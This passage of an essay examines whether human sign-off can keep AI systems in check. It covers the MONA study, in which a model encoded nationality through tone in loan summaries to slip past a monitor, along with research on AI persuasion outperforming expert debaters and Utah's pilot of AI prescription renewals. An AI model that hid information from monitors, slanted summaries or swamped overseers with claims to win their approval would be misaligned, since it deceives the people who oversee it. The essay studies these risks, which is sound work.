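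One of their experiments resembles the slanted summary. A language model first rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass the information on through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. Under MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its performance.

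The trick came back when the researchers had a separate, fixed model make the decision and rewarded the first step according to the result. The model being trained learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed model took nationality into account. For a bridge, this means that developers should not reward a design step because the engineer later signed or the city later issued the permit, even though those records would be the easiest data to collect.

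MONA only partly secures the fourth premise. The system no longer gains by setting up a later decision, but it still gains by making the current step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend steps small enough for people to evaluate accurately. An engineer who approved the span, then the material and then the connections would be following similar advice. One drawback is that MONA would be unlikely to produce anything like AlphaGo's surprising move. Its designers do not recommend it for current systems, which they consider too weak to need it.

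### Whether an AI system could talk an engineer round

A system that had learned to seek approval would also need to be persuasive enough to get it. Hackenburg and colleagues matched AI systems against expert human persuaders, including four world debating champions, in text conversations about British policy. Both sides tried to persuade ordinary participants in online surveys.

AI shifted participants' views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking with a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

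The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

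None of the experiments tested professionals who would be liable for the decision. An engineer has days instead of 14 minutes, can run her own calculations and could lose her licence. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). All of this suggests that she would be harder to persuade than the participants were. But a set of design documents can overwhelm her with claims, much as the AI systems' long replies overwhelmed participants. The effect on views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but a summary only has to persuade her until she seals the drawings.

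Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, engineers should be fairly safe from being talked into sealing the design of a dangerous bridge. Hackenburg and colleagues' results do not refute this prediction, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion and very little by donating from a £1 bonus. But most of the steering that a signature requirement would need to prevent does not harm the signatory. An engineer who accepts a sound bridge design from a slanted list of options keeps her fee and her licence, so she has little reason to resist.

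The experiment also suggests a partial remedy. A licensing board could require a short summary in a fixed format, with the weak points and rejected alternatives first. This would reduce the AI's advantage from presenting more material, although even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached debater.

### A requirement that Utah relaxed

The fifth premise is the easiest to test, because governments can change these rules. American state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but around the start of 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

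If Doctronic's AI system in Utah clears a renewal, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy, and the patient pays $4. Patients whose requests it does not clear can have a free video visit with a physician, according to Medical Economics (2026). The arrangement runs in a regulatory "sandbox", in which officials temporarily relax certain rules and watch for problems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes such renewals as routine work based on guidelines.

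Doctors review the system's early decisions, but accounts differ on how many. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that they review decisions for the first 250 patients. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, reports that they review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks on about 10% of prescriptions. If doctors reviewed only 250 renewals in total and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be about 1%, and mistakes might cluster in a class of drug that they had hardly seen.

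Utah chose a mild case, because a human prescriber had already started each treatment. A doctor who approves dozens of routine renewals a day may add little to most of them. Delay also does harm, since Medical Economics reports that renewals make up about 80% of medication activity and that late ones are a major cause of missed doses. Patients could well be better off without the second signature.

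The case still shows how a signatory requirement can weaken. The more routine a signature becomes, the easier it is to argue that it only adds delay. An engineer or doctor who signs without reading therefore undermines the fifth premise as well as the second. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, a Utah official says that the state's commerce department "draws and redraws those lines all the time". In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, says that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts quoted there want AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, but they do not oppose it.

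If more states followed, it would no longer be safe to assume that software can never become a licensed professional. Regulators could attach conditions, such as giving the system access to each patient's existing health records, which Utah's AI office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026). Those conditions and the company's agreement with the state would then limit the system, in place of a person's power to refuse.

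*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental changes could add up to people losing their influence over the economy, culture and government, even without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile system. One of the main reasons institutions have served people is that they needed people to work, pay taxes and make decisions. That reason weakens once institutions can do without them. On this view, a doctor who approves whatever the software proposes has already lost most of her influence, even though the law still requires her signature.

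*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Utah's regulators could interrupt the process there by ending the pilot, and a run of harmful prescriptions would give them a reason to. They would be less likely to notice a loss that did not look like harm. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* lists what the pilot tracks: how promptly patients get and take their medicine, access, satisfaction, safety, workflow and cost. None of these would directly measure how often a doctor renewing a prescription would have asked whether the patient still needed the drug.
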